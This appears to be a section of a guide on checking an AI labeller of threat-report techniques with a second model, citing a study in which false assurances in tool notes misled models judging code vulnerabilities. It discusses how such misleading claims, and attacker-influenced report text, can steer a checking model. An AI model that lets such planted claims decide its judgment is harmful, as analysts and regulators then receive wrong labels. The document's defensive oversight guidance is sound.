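A second language model can save reviewers' time, but it may accept the first one's output without question. *Trusting the Tool* (October 2026) studies this problem in a neighbouring field. It tested language models on whether C or C++ functions contained a vulnerability, and gave them notes from a code analysis program.

Some notes were true. Others falsely claimed that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). The models could detect either kind of lie by reading the code.

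False assurances made some models less accurate. The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes, but 64% with false assurances about the same lines. Four of seven models from a later round of tests lost between 13 and 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. For deepseek-chat, they raised the share of safe functions that it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%, apparently because an alarm led the model to look for the check, which it usually found.

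The model could often detect the false assurances but didn't check for them by default. In its normal answers, deepseek-chat disputed at least 28% of the false assurances and 80% of the false alarms. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% and 79%, respectively.

Better instructions in the main prompt didn't reliably help. One version, which presented the assurances as claims to verify, raised accuracy by 18 points on the functions used to choose it. On new functions the gain was about 8 points and was no longer statistically significant. A separate check worked better. One call to the model compared every claim with the code, and a later call made the decision with the refuted claims marked. On new functions with false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66%, while qwen-plus's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance.

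A labeller's explanation can work like one of these assurances. Suppose it proposes Data Destruction and explains that the attackers overwrote the company's files. A checker that receives this explanation may treat the overwriting as established. A safer approach is to use a separate call to check whether the report mentions overwriting, and to show the analyst the passage that supports or contradicts the claim. A claim of "No technique in this paragraph" needs the same treatment, since it can lead a checker to stop reading.

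The study used code, fabricated notes and no human analysts, so the size of the effect may be quite different for threat reports. Removing the separate checking step from the *CTI2TTP* pipeline greatly reduced its precision, which is some direct evidence that such a check helps with labels. But checkers also make mistakes, and deepseek-chat rejected 45% of the true warnings when it verified claims one at a time. A second model should therefore flag a label for an analyst rather than delete it. Researchers have tested second-model checks on code, stored reports and recorded alerts, but apparently not with analysts in a working SOC.

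### Why two checks can be little better than one

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of wrong labels. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%. But the correct formula is:

chance both miss = chance A misses × chance B misses when A has missed

If B misses 75% of the wrong labels that A misses, 15 of every 100 wrong labels get through both checks (0.20 × 0.75 = 15%) instead of 4. B catches only 5 of the 20 that A misses.

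This kind of overlap is likely because two models may have learned from the same public reports and may read a misleading sentence the same way. Using models from different companies probably helps, and is a stronger check than running the same model twice, but three different models all missed Masquerading in the sandbox reports described earlier.

A person's check can also depend on the model's. If the screen shows "confirmed by second model", the analyst may look less carefully. Hiding that message until the analyst has decided keeps the two checks more independent. The same applies when two people review a label.

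A team can measure how often two checkers miss the same errors by giving both the same set of seeded errors. If checker A misses 20 and checker B misses 15 of those 20, the second check adds little. The time might be better spent on a check that misses different errors, such as having an analyst read the report before seeing any labels.

Attackers can also influence the text a labeller reads, so a team should treat that text as untrusted.

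### Workload, training and practice

At two minutes per label and an hour per report, the monthly audits, unaided reports, seeded errors and override checks would take a little over nine hours a month. For a team of three, that is just under 2% of its working time, but it adds more than a quarter to the 33 hours the team spends reviewing 1,000 suggestions. Managers should include this time when they calculate how much a labeller saves. If the team doesn't have the time, it should accept fewer suggestions or use them only for low-stakes purposes such as search tags.

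One analyst in the interview study expected skills to fade, as map reading has, and feared a generation of staff who couldn't work without language models. The fear is reasonable, but no study seems to have measured such a decline in a SOC.

Vendor surveys don't supply the missing evidence. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a survey of 500 security professionals and leaders by Swimlane, which sells security automation. In it, 24% said AI had limited their ability to build skills. This is their opinion of their own careers, and nobody tested their skills before and after they started using AI.

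In the same survey, 92% of respondents were confident that they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. But in the phishing trial, nearly half of the analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed the attack.

Training should therefore include practice with wrong suggestions. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley argues that people can learn in a classroom how a tool fails and what to verify, but not how much to doubt a particular answer. To learn that, they need to practise where mistakes do little harm. For a labeller, analysts could work through a set of old reports with 20 known errors, then discuss the ones each of them accepted.

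The timing of errors may matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which people's early experience with a system strongly shaped how they used it later. If the first 50 suggestions a new analyst sees are all correct, the analyst may conclude that checking is a waste of time. It seems better to include some errors from the first day, although the research behind this comes from outside security operations.

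Junior analysts also need time without the tool, because many of them learn the job by sorting routine alerts and reports. A team could have them label by hand for their first few months, then keep giving every analyst some unaided reports. The four reports a month in the routine provide this practice and also help find missing labels. Over a year or two, the results would also show whether unaided performance was falling. For now, practice without the tool is only a recommendation, and nobody knows how much is enough.

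### Who answers for a wrong label

One security chief in the interview study asked, "If an LLM makes a mistake, who is responsible?" and listed the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief and the vendor as candidates. The chief added that a customer whose files have been encrypted will want accountability and won't care about the technology.

The team should decide who is responsible for wrong labels before it adopts the labeller. An analyst can fairly be held responsible for a label that he or she had the time, evidence and authority to reject. If managers expect 60 reviews an hour, they should be responsible for the errors that result, since nobody can compare a passage with several definitions in one minute. Whoever turned off review for a group of labels should be responsible for the mistakes in that group. The vendor's duties depend on the contract, which should at least require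 notice of model changes.

The interviewees from the EU had very different views of the law. One believed there were no regulations, while another considered the regulations a serious obstacle to automation.

The human-oversight duties in the EU AI Act probably don't apply to an ordinary labeller. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them, and it mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority. The nearest high-risk category covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies, but Recital 55 states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A recital guides how courts read a law but doesn't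 create rules.

The answer could change if the tool does more than label. A system that can also shut down equipment at a power plant may not be "solely" for cybersecurity. The Act separately treats AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk, so software that uses AI to score analysts on their reviews might fall under the Act even if the labeller doesn't. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, so an organisation with such a system needs to check its current deadline.

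Article 4 of the Act is broader and covers any AI system, which would include a labeller. From February 2025, it required organisations to make sure that staff who work with such a system understand it well enough. The Commission's proposal would replace this duty with a requirement for governments to encourage staff training.

Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, applies to many medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors, whether or not they use AI. It requires senior management to approve and oversee security measures. The organisation must also send the authorities a final report on any significant incident, normally within a month of its first full notification. The report must include the likely type of threat or root cause. If an analyst copies a wrong technique label into it, the organisation has misinformed its regulator, and the fact that a model suggested the label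 is unlikely to be much of a defence.

In the United States, the closest official guidance is voluntary. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations test AI systems, monitor them in use and assign responsibility for them. CISA's guide to ATT&CK mapping advises analysts to compare their labels with those of colleagues. Neither gives an audit size or an acceptable error rate for technique labels. In Bromiley's survey, 54% of respondents said there were no established frameworks for AI audits. That is largely true for technique labels, so each team will have to write down its own limits and name the person who can stop the labeller.
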